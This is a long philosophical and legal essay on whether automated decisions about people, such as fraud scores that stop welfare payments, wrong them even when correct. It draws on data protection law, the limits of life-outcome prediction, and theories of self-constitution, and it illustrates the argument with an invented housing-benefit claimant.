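# Machine determinism, human dignity and human responsibility for decisions about people

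## What it means for a machine to decide about a person

Governments, courts, employers and lenders use software to decide whether a family receives a welfare payment, whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and who gets a job interview or a loan. Much of the criticism of this software concerns its mistakes and the groups they harm most. A separate argument is that a machine's decision can wrong a person even when the result is correct. On this view, the person loses things that accuracy cannot make up for: human dignity (equal standing with every other human being), a say in who others take them to be, a hearing, and a human who answers for the decision. People who accept this argument usually conclude that there is a right to a human decision, meaning a moral or legal claim to have a human, and not only a machine, decide one's case. France wrote a version of that right into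 law in 1978.

In an invented case, Maria receives housing benefit from her city. The housing office runs a program that gives each claimant a fraud score between 0 and 1 and stops payment to anyone who scores above 0.65. Maria scores 0.70. Her benefit stops at the end of the month, and she learns of it from a letter that nobody at the office has read. The score is calibrated, which means that it matches the frequency of fraud. Of every hundred claimants who score 0.70, about seventy have claimed fraudulently and about thirty are honest. If the argument is sound, Maria has a complaint whichever group she belongs to.

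### Decisions and profiles

It is not obvious that software can decide anything. In *Minding the machine*, a commentary on European data protection law, the legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2000) writes that deciding about someone ordinarily means taking an attitude or stance towards that person. The stance must bind whoever takes it, at least enough that action is likely to follow. An office that calls a program's output "advice" but routinely acts on it has still made a decision. An employer who tests applicants and hires none of them has also made a decision, even though their situation has not changed.

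A sceptic will object that programs have no attitudes. Bygrave replied that a program's logical steps may resemble human reasoning closely enough for the law to treat them alike, and that in any case whoever is responsible for programming the software remains in the background as a human decision-maker. But if the programmer is the decision-maker, Maria has already had her human decision and has nothing further to ask for.

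An automated decision about a person is usually defined as one in which no human judges the case between the machine's output and its effect. A human in the loop is someone who has the power to change the result at that point, but merely having a person present does not make the decision a human one. Bygrave similarly reads "solely" in the European rule on "solely" automated decisions as covering cases where an official signs the letter but no one has actively assessed the output.

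Most of the disputed decisions rest on profiling, which means inferring a person's characteristics from data and treating the person accordingly. Bygrave divides it into two stages. First someone builds a profile by searching personal data for patterns and drawing assumptions from them about which characteristics tend to occur together. Then an institution applies the profile to select people or make decisions about them. Maria's housing office might have built its profile from the records of past claimants, all strangers to her, among whom those with two changes of address in a year and irregular earnings more often turned out to be cheating. It applied the profile when it ran her record through the program. Bygrave points out that the European rule of 1995 restricted only how profiles were applied, though limits on use are bound to affect which profiles people build. The argument from dignity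 and responsibility is also strongest at the second stage, where an institution does something to a particular person.

### Rules, scores and language models

In a fixed-rule system, programmers write the conditions in advance, such as paying no benefit if household income exceeds a set amount. The program applies these conditions without changing them, so a claimant who knows the rule and her own income can check the result by hand. Bygrave notes in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights* that people tend to overestimate how far newer techniques have replaced such programs. A program has nothing to learn where the law leaves no discretion, as in many systems that calculate and pay social benefits.

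Statistical scoring works differently. The American legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), describes the most common form as a function f(x) that returns an output y for any input x. Here x is what the office has on record about a claimant and y is the fraud score. Developers collect past cases already labelled "fraud" or "no fraud" and let an algorithm adjust the function until its outputs fit the labels as well as possible. They refine it on a second set of cases and then run it on new people. The function captures correlation, not cause. It may link changes of address to fraud without any information about why people move. Bygrave expected public bodies to use such methods at the edges of their fixed-rule systems, for instance to choose where to look for misuse of public money. Maria's score is of this kind, but it stops her payment, whereas a more cautious office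 would have sent an inspector.

Large language models are a third kind of system. Developers train them on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train them further to follow instructions. An office could give such a model Maria's whole file, including her letters, along with the benefit regulations and a page of instructions in plain English. The model would return a recommendation with several paragraphs of reasons. If the office also connects the model to its payment system, the model can stop her payments and write to her. The written instructions may take the place of a score and a threshold. The model can give different answers on different runs with the same file, and the reasons it gives do not necessarily describe the computation that produced the answer.

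Language models change the argument somewhat. If Maria writes down that she moved twice because her first landlord sold the building, a language model can take that into account, whereas a score leaves it out. Huq wrote in 2020 that nobody in the literature was suggesting that machine learning could answer ethical questions, but language models now answer them on request. Anyone who thinks a human should still decide has to explain what is missing from an answer that takes Maria's explanation into account and includes reasons.

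### When the human comes in

People help shape the decisions in all of these systems. Huq lists the human contributions to machine learning. Designers choose the type of algorithm, which is partly a matter of judgement because each type favours certain patterns over others. They choose the data, which people produced and which can carry those people's prejudices. Records of past arrests, for example, reflect what police officers believed about who commits crime. Designers also label examples, tune the settings and maintain the system once it is running. Even Google's 2017 project to have one learning algorithm build others needed an engineer to guide part of the search.

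In Maria's case, people decided that the records of past claimants were good enough to learn from, what the program should predict, and that the threshold should be 0.65. "Fraud" in those records can only mean what earlier investigators recorded as fraud. With the same record and the same program, Maria would have kept her benefit if the threshold had been 0.75. If the score is calibrated, a threshold of 0.65 means that the office accepts 35 wrongful stops for every hundred claimants who score exactly 0.65. An office that chose this threshold to minimise total harm would be treating a wrongful stop as about 1.9 times (0.65/0.35) as bad as a missed fraud, which is a value judgment that no data could have settled.

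Huq argues that a right to a decision with some human element would therefore be empty, since every decision has one. People can intelligibly demand instead that a human judge their case after the machine has classified it. Huq compares this to the legal distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit is set before anyone drives, whereas a court works out what "reasonable care" required only after the accident. A right to a human decision resembles a standard because it requires someone to make the final decision afterwards, with the particular case in view.

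Huq then asks why the timing should matter. He warns that without an answer the right is little more than an aesthetic preference, and he goes on to reject the main justifications for it. Maria's position suggests one answer. The designers judged a class of cases without knowing that she existed, she could tell them nothing, and nobody can now ask them why her benefit stopped. The main dispute is whether that is a wrong or merely a fact about how large institutions work.

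Huq notes that the law has not settled whether a reviewer must reconsider the decision on its merits or check that the procedure ran correctly. An official who confirms that the program used Maria's current address has checked the procedure but has not judged her case. It also matters whether a human gets involved before or after the decision takes effect. A right of appeal brings in a human afterward, and Maria may owe two months' rent by the time anyone hears her.

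Huq takes a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that shows what people often hope for from a human. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, did not get federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result. The case supports human review as a way of catching errors, though a better program might have caught this one. The claim that a correct decision can also wrong someone needs other support.

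Part of that support comes from older law about who must judge and how. The common-law rules of natural justice require a decision-maker to hear the person concerned and to be unbiased. English judges applied these rules to officials as well as to courts long before computers existed. The United States Constitution guarantees due process, which means fair procedure before the state takes a person's life, liberty or property. Huq sums up the core of the doctrine as notice and some kind of hearing, and he concedes that it is hard to make sense of a hearing without a natural person who either listens or reads what the person concerned has sent in.

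### The French law of 1978

The demand for a human decision first entered data protection law in France. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, trace it to 1974, when the deputy Pierre-Bernard Cousté proposed a commission to monitor the effects of computing on private life and individual freedoms. Two years later, Jacques Chirac's government presented a broader bill. Its second article provided that no judicial or administrative decision involving an assessment of human behaviour could rest solely on automated data processing. Its third gave people a right to know and contest the data and logic used against them in such processing.

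Parliament reworked the bill in the autumn of 1977. In October the Communist senators Lederman, Rosette and Ooghe (1977) proposed a rival bill, *Proposition de loi sur les libertés, les fichiers et l'informatique*, and said they feared that files would produce a stereotyped image of a person. In November the Senate's Law Committee reported on the government's bill and asked for a stricter rule for the courts. It wanted judicial decisions to remain "certainly fallible, but essentially human" (Celeste and De Gregorio's translation), and it held that people should not escape their responsibilities, above all that of judging others. The committee conceded that human judges make mistakes, so its reason for keeping them cannot have been that they make fewer than machines.

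A week later the Senate voted for a two-paragraph version of Article 2, which appears in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (1977) and, unchanged, in the definitive text of 21 December, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). Both paragraphs concern decisions that involve an assessment of human behaviour, and they restrict the use of automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. A court may not use such processing as a basis for its decision (*pour fondement*), while an administrative body or a private party may not use it as the sole basis (*pour seul fondement*). Under the resulting law, Maria's housing office could have relied on her score if something else also supported the decision, but a criminal court could not have relied on it. A program that merely compared her income with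 a limit would probably have fallen outside both paragraphs, since it assesses no behaviour.

The first article declared that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm, among other things, "human identity". Article 3 protected people's right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. Huq found little sign that the ban on automated decisions had much practical effect, but it mattered more as a model for other lawmakers.

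### The Commission's two fears, and the American contrast

In 1990 the European Commission, the executive that drafts European legislation, proposed a directive on data protection with a clause derived from the French one. Bygrave quotes the two reasons it gave. The first was that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and an institution that decides solely on the basis of a person's "data shadow" deprives the person of "the capacity to influence decision-making processes". A data shadow is the recorded image of a person that an institution acts on in place of the person. The second was that the output of sophisticated software has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and thereby abdicate responsibility. The tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly is now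 called automation bias.

Huq calls the first reason, at least as Bygrave reports it, a tautology, because saying that automation reduces the part people play in decisions restates what automation is without explaining what is bad about it. That criticism seems too quick, because the Commission was thinking of the part played by the person whose case it is. A human official can deny Maria that part just as thoroughly by deciding from the file and never asking her anything. On the Commission's own reasoning, the problem is deciding from the data shadow alone, and adding a human who looks only at the data shadow would not solve it. The second fear makes the problem worse, since it gives grounds to expect that a human in the loop will often do little more than approve the output. Bygrave sees a deeper worry behind both reasons, that the data shadow threatens to usurp a person's own authority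 over who he or she is, and with it the person's dignity.

The clause became Article 15 of the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 22 of the current law, the General Data Protection Regulation, replaced it.

Meg Leta Jones's *The right to a human in the loop* (2017) compares how European and American lawmakers thought about automated processing. In Europe she finds a right to a human in the loop, meant to protect the dignity of the person whose data the machine processes. In the United States she finds a legal tradition that promoted full automation and celebrated computers as fair and objective. The apparent objectivity that worried the Commission appealed to the Americans, with some reason, since a program that applies one threshold to everyone cannot favour an official's relatives. Huq warns against confidently attributing the difference to a European taste for dignity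 and an American one for liberty, because the origins of the European clause are so obscure. American law also contains a possible basis for a right to a human decision in its guarantees of due process and trial by jury.

### The argument in premises

French and European lawmakers never set out their reasoning in full, but their argument can be reconstructed. Its defenders need not accept every demand in the second premise, since one serious demand that only a human can meet would be enough. The argument needs another premise, about whether human reviewers do what it requires of them, to get from the claim that someone has been wronged to the claim that they have a right.

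1. An automated decision settles what happens to a person on the strength of a data shadow, and no human judges the case between the machine's output and its effect.
2. In serious matters people may demand more than a correct result. They may demand that others not treat them as though the data about them fixed the answer (the practice that critics call machine determinism), that they have a say in who others take them to be, that someone hear them and give them reasons, and that someone answer for the decision.
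3. Only a human who judges the particular case can meet these demands. The machine cannot, and neither can the people who designed it beforehand.
4. Whoever decides a serious matter about people and leaves these demands unmet wrongs them, whether or not the result is correct.
5. Therefore an automated decision in a serious matter wrongs the person, even when it is correct.
6. Human reviewers would in practice meet the demands, at a cost worth paying.
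7. Therefore people have a right to a human decision in serious matters: a human must judge the case after the machine has classified it and before the result takes effect.

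## Machine determinism and the treatment of people as fixed by their data

The demand that people not be treated as fixed by their data combines two separate complaints. The first is that an institution lets a machine's output decide the outcome. Maria's benefit stops when her score passes 0.65, because nobody at the housing office does anything else with the score. The second is that an institution treats a pattern in other people's records as though it fixed what a person has done or will do. Most past claimants with a record like Maria's had cheated, so the office acts as if it had found out that she cheated.

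Each practice can happen without the other. A program that compares Maria's income with the legal limit settles the outcome, but it attributes nothing to her beyond what her payslips show. A caseworker without a computer can decide that people who move twice in a year are hiding something, and leave Maria's letter about the moves unopened. Maria's office does both, which is worse than either alone because once the output settles the outcome, no fact about her can correct the pattern. The Wisconsin Supreme Court addressed the first practice in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Huq reports that the court refused to let a risk score be the determinative factor in whether to supervise an offender in the community.

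Metaphysical determinism is a different idea: the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including every choice. Someone who believes this can still object to what the office did, since two changes of address and some irregular earnings are a very small part of the past. Technological determinism is a theory of history in which technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. It matters here mainly because officials use it as an excuse when they say they had no choice but to automate.

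### What a score of 0.70 shows

Of 1,000 claimants who score 0.70, about 700 have cheated and about 300 have not, and the office stops payment to all 1,000. If it raises the threshold to 0.75, all 1,000 keep their money, including those who cheated. No threshold can separate the two groups, because the program gave them all the same score.

An official who knew only Maria's score should be about 70% confident that she cheated, and would have good reason to look into her case before that of a claimant who scored 0.05. But the score does not show that she cheated. She either made a false claim or did not, so the 70% reflects the office's limited knowledge rather than a tendency in her to cheat.

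The score also depends on which facts the developers chose to record. Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 moved because a landlord sold their building, and that only 50 of these cheated, compared with 650 of the other 750. A second program that recorded why people moved would score the first group at 0.20 and the rest at about 0.87. Both programs are calibrated, yet Maria scores 0.70 on the first and 0.20 on the second with no change in her life. At the same threshold, the second program wrongly stops 100 people instead of 300, but it misses 50 frauds. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Everyone belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and an office cannot tell from calibration alone which group to use.

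Orwat (2024), in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, objects to the word "prediction" on similar grounds. He argues that when researchers say they predict something about a person, they are assigning that person to a category, often one that developers have built, like Maria's, from other people's records. He adds that a category can become hard to leave if a system's results are fed back into it uncorrected and later versions learn from them. If the office recorded Maria's stopped payment as fraud, her case would help raise the next score for her and everyone who resembles her.

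The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), makes a much stronger claim, that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". Taken literally, this is wrong, because it would mean that the office had no more reason to inspect Maria than to inspect a claimant who scored 0.05, and that a patient had no reason to prefer a treatment that works for 90% of people over one that works for 10%. Susienka is more convincing when she says that she herself deserves a judgment about her own case and not a report on people who are like her in a few respects. The rate of cheating among people with Maria's record is evidence about whether Maria cheated, but an office that looks only at that rate has not established whether she did.

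### The claim to be treated as an individual

Critics often express this complaint as a right to be treated as an individual. That right is hard to state without ruling out all selection. Shin (2016) points out in *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons over Groups* that anyone who selects by a criterion sorts people into groups. This includes a college that rejects applicants who never finished high school and a choir that rejects people who are tone-deaf.

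American discrimination law deals with this by restricting only certain classifications, such as race and sex. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles public utility's policy of making female employees pay more into their pensions because women live longer on average. The Court held that even a true generalisation about a class is not reason enough to disqualify a member whom it does not fit. That rule would not help Maria, because people who move often are not a protected class. Shin doubts that the law would apply even to an employer who irrationally disliked people from St. Louis.

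Huq quotes a more general test from the Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, under which a decision-maker must use "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical" that is "reasonably available". Decision-makers may use statistics under this test, but they fail it if they ignore everything else. Maria's office fails if her letter was in the file and played no part in the decision. The test does not favour humans as such, because a language model that took the letter into account might pass, while a hurried official who skipped it would fail.

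The American legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson ties the claim to autonomy, meaning a person's capacity to shape her own life through her choices. On his account, people who judge someone treat her as an individual if they give reasonable weight to the available and relevant evidence of how she has used that capacity and, when judging her choices, do so without disparaging her ability to make them. If Maria has reported every change in her income for six years, that is evidence of how she chooses to deal with the office, but her landlord's sale of the building is not. Scoring programs commonly mix the two kinds of fact. According to Rubel, Castro and Pham's *Algorithms and Autonomy*, COMPAS, which produced the risk score in *Loomis*, draws on prior arrests and substance abuse but also on residential stability.

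Eidelson's second condition comes closest to describing what is wrong with treating people as fixed by their data. An official who reasons that "most people in Maria's position cheat, so she did" ignores that Maria decided for herself whether to cheat. Officials can reason this way about each other, claimants and whole neighbourhoods without any software.

The best-known objection to all such claims is that human judgment generalises too. It comes from Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar who defended much profiling in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A caseworker who finds Maria's story plausible is comparing it with stories she has heard from other claimants, and she probably cannot say how often such stories turn out to be true. With a score of 0.70, the office can at least check whether the prediction comes true for about 70% of the people who receive that score.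 *Differences that make a difference* likewise treats profiling, including everyday stereotyping, as a universal feature of human thinking.

Evidence about the individual also relies on generalisation. Suppose a neighbour reports that Maria has an undeclared partner living with her. The report counts as evidence only because such reports, made by other neighbours about other claimants, are usually true. So nobody can meet a demand for judgment free of generalisation, or for evidence free of probability. Some evidence may still be better than other evidence for a particular purpose.

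### Evidence that depends on what the person did

Huq rejects the claim to an individualised decision as a basis for a right to a human one, but discusses a distinction, drawn by the philosopher Martin Smith, that Schauer's objection does not undermine. In Smith's example, a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes on that basis that it is blue now. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. The owner's belief may be highly probable, but the friend's is sensitive to the truth, because she would have believed something else had the screen been another colour. If both are wrong, the owner can put it down to bad luck, but the friend has reason to have her eyes checked.

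A bank statement that shows undeclared wages is like what the friend saw, because it would very probably not show the wages if Maria had not earned them. Her fraud score is like the owner's belief. It is based on her moves and the pattern of her earnings, so she would have scored 0.70 however honest she had been. The same is true of all 1,000 claimants. The office is right about 700 of them, but it would have stopped their payments for the same reason if they had been innocent. A correct decision can be open to complaint for at least this reason.

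Some American courts have drawn a similar line, refusing to impose liability for an accident on "mathematical chances" alone. Huq accepts that sensitivity matters when officials establish a past fact to hold someone responsible, because a penalty that falls on people whatever they do cannot deter them. But he argues that the interest in deterrence belongs to the state, not the person. He adds that most public uses of machine learning predict the future rather than establish past facts. He sees no obvious objection to using general statistics for prediction, since governments already rely on them to require seat belts and vaccinations. He also says that machines can use individual evidence and humans can rely on statistics.

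The last reply is correct. A program that matched Maria's claim against her wage records would use evidence that depends on her conduct. The argument therefore supports her right to be judged on better evidence, but does not by itself establish a right to have a human decide.

The reply about deterrence is weaker. Maria also has an interest in living under rules that she can comply with by being honest, and a system that stops her money whether or not she is honest takes that away. Her case also falls within the exception that Huq allows. The letter accuses her of something she has supposedly already done, even though developers may say that the program "predicts" fraud.

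Real predictions are harder. A court deciding on bail cannot have evidence that depends on whether the defendant will flee, because he has not yet fled or stayed. Detaining him on a risk score still differs from enforcing a seat-belt law, which applies to every driver and attributes nothing to anyone, because the judge singles out one person for what others with similar records did. The defendant can ask the court to weigh what he himself has chosen to do, and to consider first any measures that leave him free to prove the forecast wrong, such as a reminder to appear or a duty to report. The court might then detain him anyway. No theory of evidence can settle how much error he should have to bear for the safety of others.

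### Engaging with people and managing them

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment* offers a more human way to describe what is missing from Maria's treatment. He contrasted two attitudes people can take to one another. Someone who takes the participant attitude deals with another person as a party to a relationship, and so can resent what she does, feel grateful for it or forgive it. Someone who takes the objective attitude sees her as something to manage, treat or train, and perhaps to guard against. Strawson did not think the objective attitude was always wrong. People take it towards small children and the severely ill, and sometimes towards ordinary adults for the sake of policy or as a relief from the strain of involvement.

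He was writing about determinism in metaphysics, and he argued that even if it were true, people would have no reason to abandon the participant attitude, which is too deeply part of human life for a general theory to dislodge. If he was right, a housing office cannot justify its treatment of Maria by pointing out that her behaviour has causes.

An accusation of fraud belongs to the participant attitude. The accuser is saying that someone lied, and that person would naturally respond by denying it, explaining or apologising. The office accuses Maria after handling her purely as a risk, and it stops her money before any response from her can count. Susienka makes the related point that holding one another responsible is part of how people recognise each other as moral agents. If the office had used the same score to choose which claimants to remind to update their address, it would also have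 been managing them, but few would have felt wronged.

Strawson's distinction has limits as an argument against automation. An agency with 100,000 claimants has to manage most of them most of the time, and human officials take the objective attitude every day. The distinction helps identify the decisions in which people are owed more than this, namely those that blame someone, but it does not show that a human official will provide it.

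### How predictable lives are

Treating people as fixed by their data would be easier to defend if the data came close to determining what they do. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge, in 2017 and reported it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Nearly all the variables were collected between the child's birth and age nine. Researchers also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, including the child's school grades, eviction and whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and had to predict those outcomes for the rest.

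The organisers scored 160 teams by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predicting the average for every family. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a model with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or a close substitute. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than the best ones were to the actual outcomes. For eviction and job loss, the large errors were in the predictions for families who experienced them.

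When a calibrated score has a low R², few people can score far above the average, because R² equals the variance of the scores divided by the variance of the outcome. An outcome that happens to one person in ten has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With an R² of 0.05, the scores have a variance of only 0.0045, so they mostly lie within about 0.07 of the average of 0.10. No more than about 12 people in 1,000 could score 0.70 or above. If an agency gives a larger share of people such scores for an outcome this rare and this hard to predict, its scores are not calibrated.

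Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the study to look for the sources of the errors. One source is events that happen between the end of the data and the outcome.

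Those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including whether the child's parents were married to each other (R² of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

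These results do not apply directly to a benefits office. Cantrell and colleagues predicted six years ahead using data from about 2,100 families, while agencies often predict weeks or months ahead using far more cases. They also used standard methods and left out newer ones. And any fraud by Maria would already have happened, so records may show more about it than they would about a future event.

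A Dutch competition removed some of these limits. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*, asked researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some teams used government registers covering about six million people and going back to the mid-1990s. The best register model identified 64% of those who went on to have a child. Of the people it predicted would have a child, 55% did. A language model trained on life histories did slightly worse than an older statistical method, though the entries date from 2024 and today's models are stronger. More data of the same kind would have helped little, since the gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 people.

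Sivak and colleagues also estimated how good any prediction could be, given the role of chance in conception and pregnancy. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of parents a model finds with the share of its picks that are correct, and equals 1 when the model makes no mistakes. They estimated a ceiling between 0.88 and 0.96 for the registers, while the best register model scored 0.59. Much of the gap may come from missing information or imperfect methods, so better systems could narrow it.

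A second group of teams used a survey with only 1,382 usable respondents and reached a score of 0.76. Births were more common in that sample, which raises the score, but after the researchers adjusted for this, the small survey still did no worse than the registers. The main reason seems to be that the survey included a question about whether and when people meant to have a child. That answer alone gave a score of 0.64, and the two models that the researchers retrained without it did substantially worse. Dutch respondents had little reason to lie about their plans, but a claimant under suspicion may have plenty, so Maria's office would still need to check what she told it. The office could ask her by questionnaire just as well as through an official.

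## Self-constitution and the authority to say who one is

When Maria tells the office that she will report every change in her income, she is making a commitment as well as giving information, and it is largely up to her whether her statement turns out to be true. A questionnaire records her answer only as more data about her. Philosophers call it self-constitution when people make their own identities through their choices, their commitments and the accounts they give of themselves. If people do make their identities this way, an institution that decides who they are from a profile may be taking over a decision that belongs to them.

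### Acting on principles one can endorse

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity*, her Tanner Lectures of 1992, starts from the fact that people can step back from their desires. Suppose Maria earns some cash at a weekend job and wants to leave it off her benefit form. She can notice this desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. Another desire will not settle the question, because she can ask the same about it. She needs a principle for choosing between her desires, and she will regard the principle she acts on as an expression of herself.

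Korsgaard calls the self-conception behind such a principle a practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself". Most people have several, such as friend, citizen or member of a religion, and each gives them reasons to do some things and forbids others. If Maria values herself as someone who deals honestly, she has to declare the money. By living up to her standards, she also makes herself one agent rather than a series of impulses. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard adds that people's reasons for regarding themselves as the same agent over time are practical, not metaphysical. They have one life to lead and cannot lead it without treating their future choices as their own.

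A fraud score resembles a theory about what someone is as a matter of scientific fact. A practical identity is not such a theory, so the two need not conflict. An outsider may be right that 70% of people with Maria's record cheat, but that figure doesn't settle what Maria should write on the form. If she concluded that she would cheat because people like her usually do, she would be treating her own choice as something that happens to her. Korsgaard's account explains why a prediction cannot replace a person's decision, but it does not show that the office wrongs Maria by making the prediction.

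### Telling one's own story

Another American philosopher, Marya Schechtman, distinguishes two questions a person can mean by "Who am I?" in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996). An amnesiac wants to know which person she is, while a confused adolescent wants to know which beliefs and values are truly hers. Schechtman thinks philosophers have neglected the adolescent's question, and according to Metapsychology's review of the book, she holds that this question is the one that matters for practical concerns such as blame and compensation.

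Schechtman answers that people constitute themselves by organising their experience into an implicit narrative, which they need not tell aloud. For Maria, the sale of her building, the months in a friend's spare room and the search for a flat she could afford are one episode, while the program records two changes of address. In *Morality is nothing but a story we tell ourselves*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Schechtman writes that people learn to narrate their lives largely by reminiscing with others. She denies that we are simply whoever we say we are. A man who believes he is Napoleon has not become Napoleon, because a self-narrative has to fit the basic facts and make sense to other people.

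Galen Strawson, the son of P. F. Strawson, objects that some people do not experience their lives as stories. He counts himself among those he calls Episodics, who have no sense that the self they now experience was there in the distant past or will be there in the distant future. Mackenzie and Poltera (2010), in *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy*, reply that a self-narrative need not be self-conscious or cover a whole life. They also cite Elyn Saks's memoir of schizophrenia, which describes the suffering and loss of agency that come when moments no longer connect. But her illness does not show that Strawson, who is well, is missing anything. Maria's complaint does not depend on this dispute, because an Episodic claimant can still explain why she moved and have plans that the office ruins.

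Another objection matters more in practice. *Surviving Personal Identity Theory* (Plantikow, 2008) argues that Schechtman takes for granted what counts as reality and so excludes many people with psychiatric disabilities from full personhood. Mackenzie and Poltera also find her conditions too strict. A person's claim to have an office consider their account cannot depend on whether they can tell it coherently. If it did, people who were ill or frightened would have the weakest claim to attention, though they may need it most.

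### Profiles in German constitutional law

German judges reached a related idea before either philosopher published hers. The census planned for 1983 required residents to answer questions about their work, housing and religious membership, and those who refused faced a fine. Officials could also use some of the answers to correct local civil registers. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, the Federal Constitutional Court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of human dignity and the free development of personality. This right means that people may, in principle, decide for themselves whether their personal data is disclosed and how it is used.

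The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that computers could combine data from separate sources into nearly complete personality profiles, while the person concerned could neither properly check their accuracy nor control their use. People who cannot tell what others know about them will also hold back. Someone who expects the authorities to record who attends a demonstration may stay at home. This harm comes before any decision, because people change how they live when they expect to be recorded. The court added that no data could any longer be assumed insignificant, since a harmless item, such as Maria's changes of address, may matter once someone combines it with others.

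The court upheld most of the census but struck down several rules on sharing the answers, including the comparison with the registers. It also held that the new right has limits. Information about people does not belong to them alone, because they develop their personalities among others and the information reflects social reality. The state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest if a clear and proportionate law allows it. Maria's office could therefore require her to declare her income. The judgment did not oblige officials to accept a person's own account of herself.

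The Federal Constitutional Court (2019) came closer to addressing profiling. It extended the right to dealings between private parties and said that it protects people against others who use their data in opaque ways to attribute to them "personal characteristics, types or profiles over which they have no control". This remark did not decide the case, which concerned magazine articles, and the judges held that the right did not apply there. They also said that the right gives people "substantial influence" over the information others attribute to them, but not sole power to determine how others portray them.

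### Constitutive authority and cognitive sovereignty

Bygrave saw a similar, deeper worry behind the European Commission's 1990 proposal, that data shadows threaten a person's "constitutive authority". Both the term and the interpretation are his own, not the Commission's. In his later chapter on machine learning, he traces the European rules to a fear for human dignity "in the face of machine determinism", and to a wish that humans keep the primary role in constituting themselves.

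The same chapter defends what Bygrave calls cognitive sovereignty, which is people's ability and entitlement to understand their surroundings and their own place in them with reasonable accuracy, especially where this affects their choices. He took the term from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued in the 1980s that people could no longer judge from their own experience what endangered them. Beck seemed to want people to rely mainly on themselves. Bygrave thinks that is impossible, and asks only that they be able to get and use reliable knowledge from others. He bases the entitlement on dignity, because people learn who they are partly by learning where they stand in relation to others. A neighbourhood or profession can share this interest, for example when a program treats everyone in it as a risk.

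Cognitive sovereignty is a weaker demand than constitutive authority. If the housing office explained exactly how it calculates fraud scores, Maria would understand her position and might find an error to challenge. But if there were no error, she would have no more say than before in what the office took her to be.

### The incomputable self

In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt (2019) explains more fully how other people's descriptions become part of a person's identity. She draws on the American philosopher George Herbert Mead's distinction between the "I" and the "me". The "me" is the self as seen from outside, formed by how other people and institutions describe and treat a person. The "I" responds to this picture and can revise or resist it. The ambiguity of language leaves room for this response.

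Hildebrandt concludes that human beings are incomputable, by which she means that anyone who computes a person's interactions could have done it in several ways and arrived at a different identity each time. Maria's score of 0.70 on one program and 0.20 on another is a small example. Hildebrandt rejects the idea that some hidden core of a person escapes calculation. In her view, people exercise their agency by finding their way among these possible identities, and institutions diminish that agency when they consistently act on one of them. This can happen even when the inference is correct. A careers service that steers a girl away from engineering because of her profile changes her life whether or not she would have enjoyed engineering.

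This argument needs more than the fact that a person can be modelled in several ways, because the same is true of the weather, which cannot be wronged. People differ from the weather because, as Mead pointed out, they can respond to what others make of them. Hildebrandt's contrast between ambiguous language and data is also weaker now that language models write their assessments in prose. Maria could dispute the wording of such an assessment, but that would help her only if her reply could change the result. Rather than reject machine learning, Hildebrandt wants the people it affects to take part in designing and contesting it, a practice she calls "agonistic machine learning".

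### The argument and its social premise

Together these ideas support the following argument:

1. Who a person is in social life depends partly on whether others take up her own account of herself, that is, let it count in how they treat her.
2. An institution that acts on a profile alone gives that account no weight.
3. In serious matters, its decisions also close off lives that the person might have led, and so limit who she can become.
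4. People have a claim to a leading part in settling who others take them to be and who they can become.
5. Therefore an institution that decides a serious matter on a profile alone wrongs the person, even if the profile is accurate.

On Korsgaard's account of agency, the first premise looks doubtful. Maria makes herself honest by acting honestly, and a false accusation cannot undo that, just as a wrongful conviction does not make an innocent person guilty. Other people cannot make her an agent, or stop her from being one, by how they classify her. The argument therefore needs a social account of identity, such as Mead's, or the part of Schechtman's account that gives other people a role.

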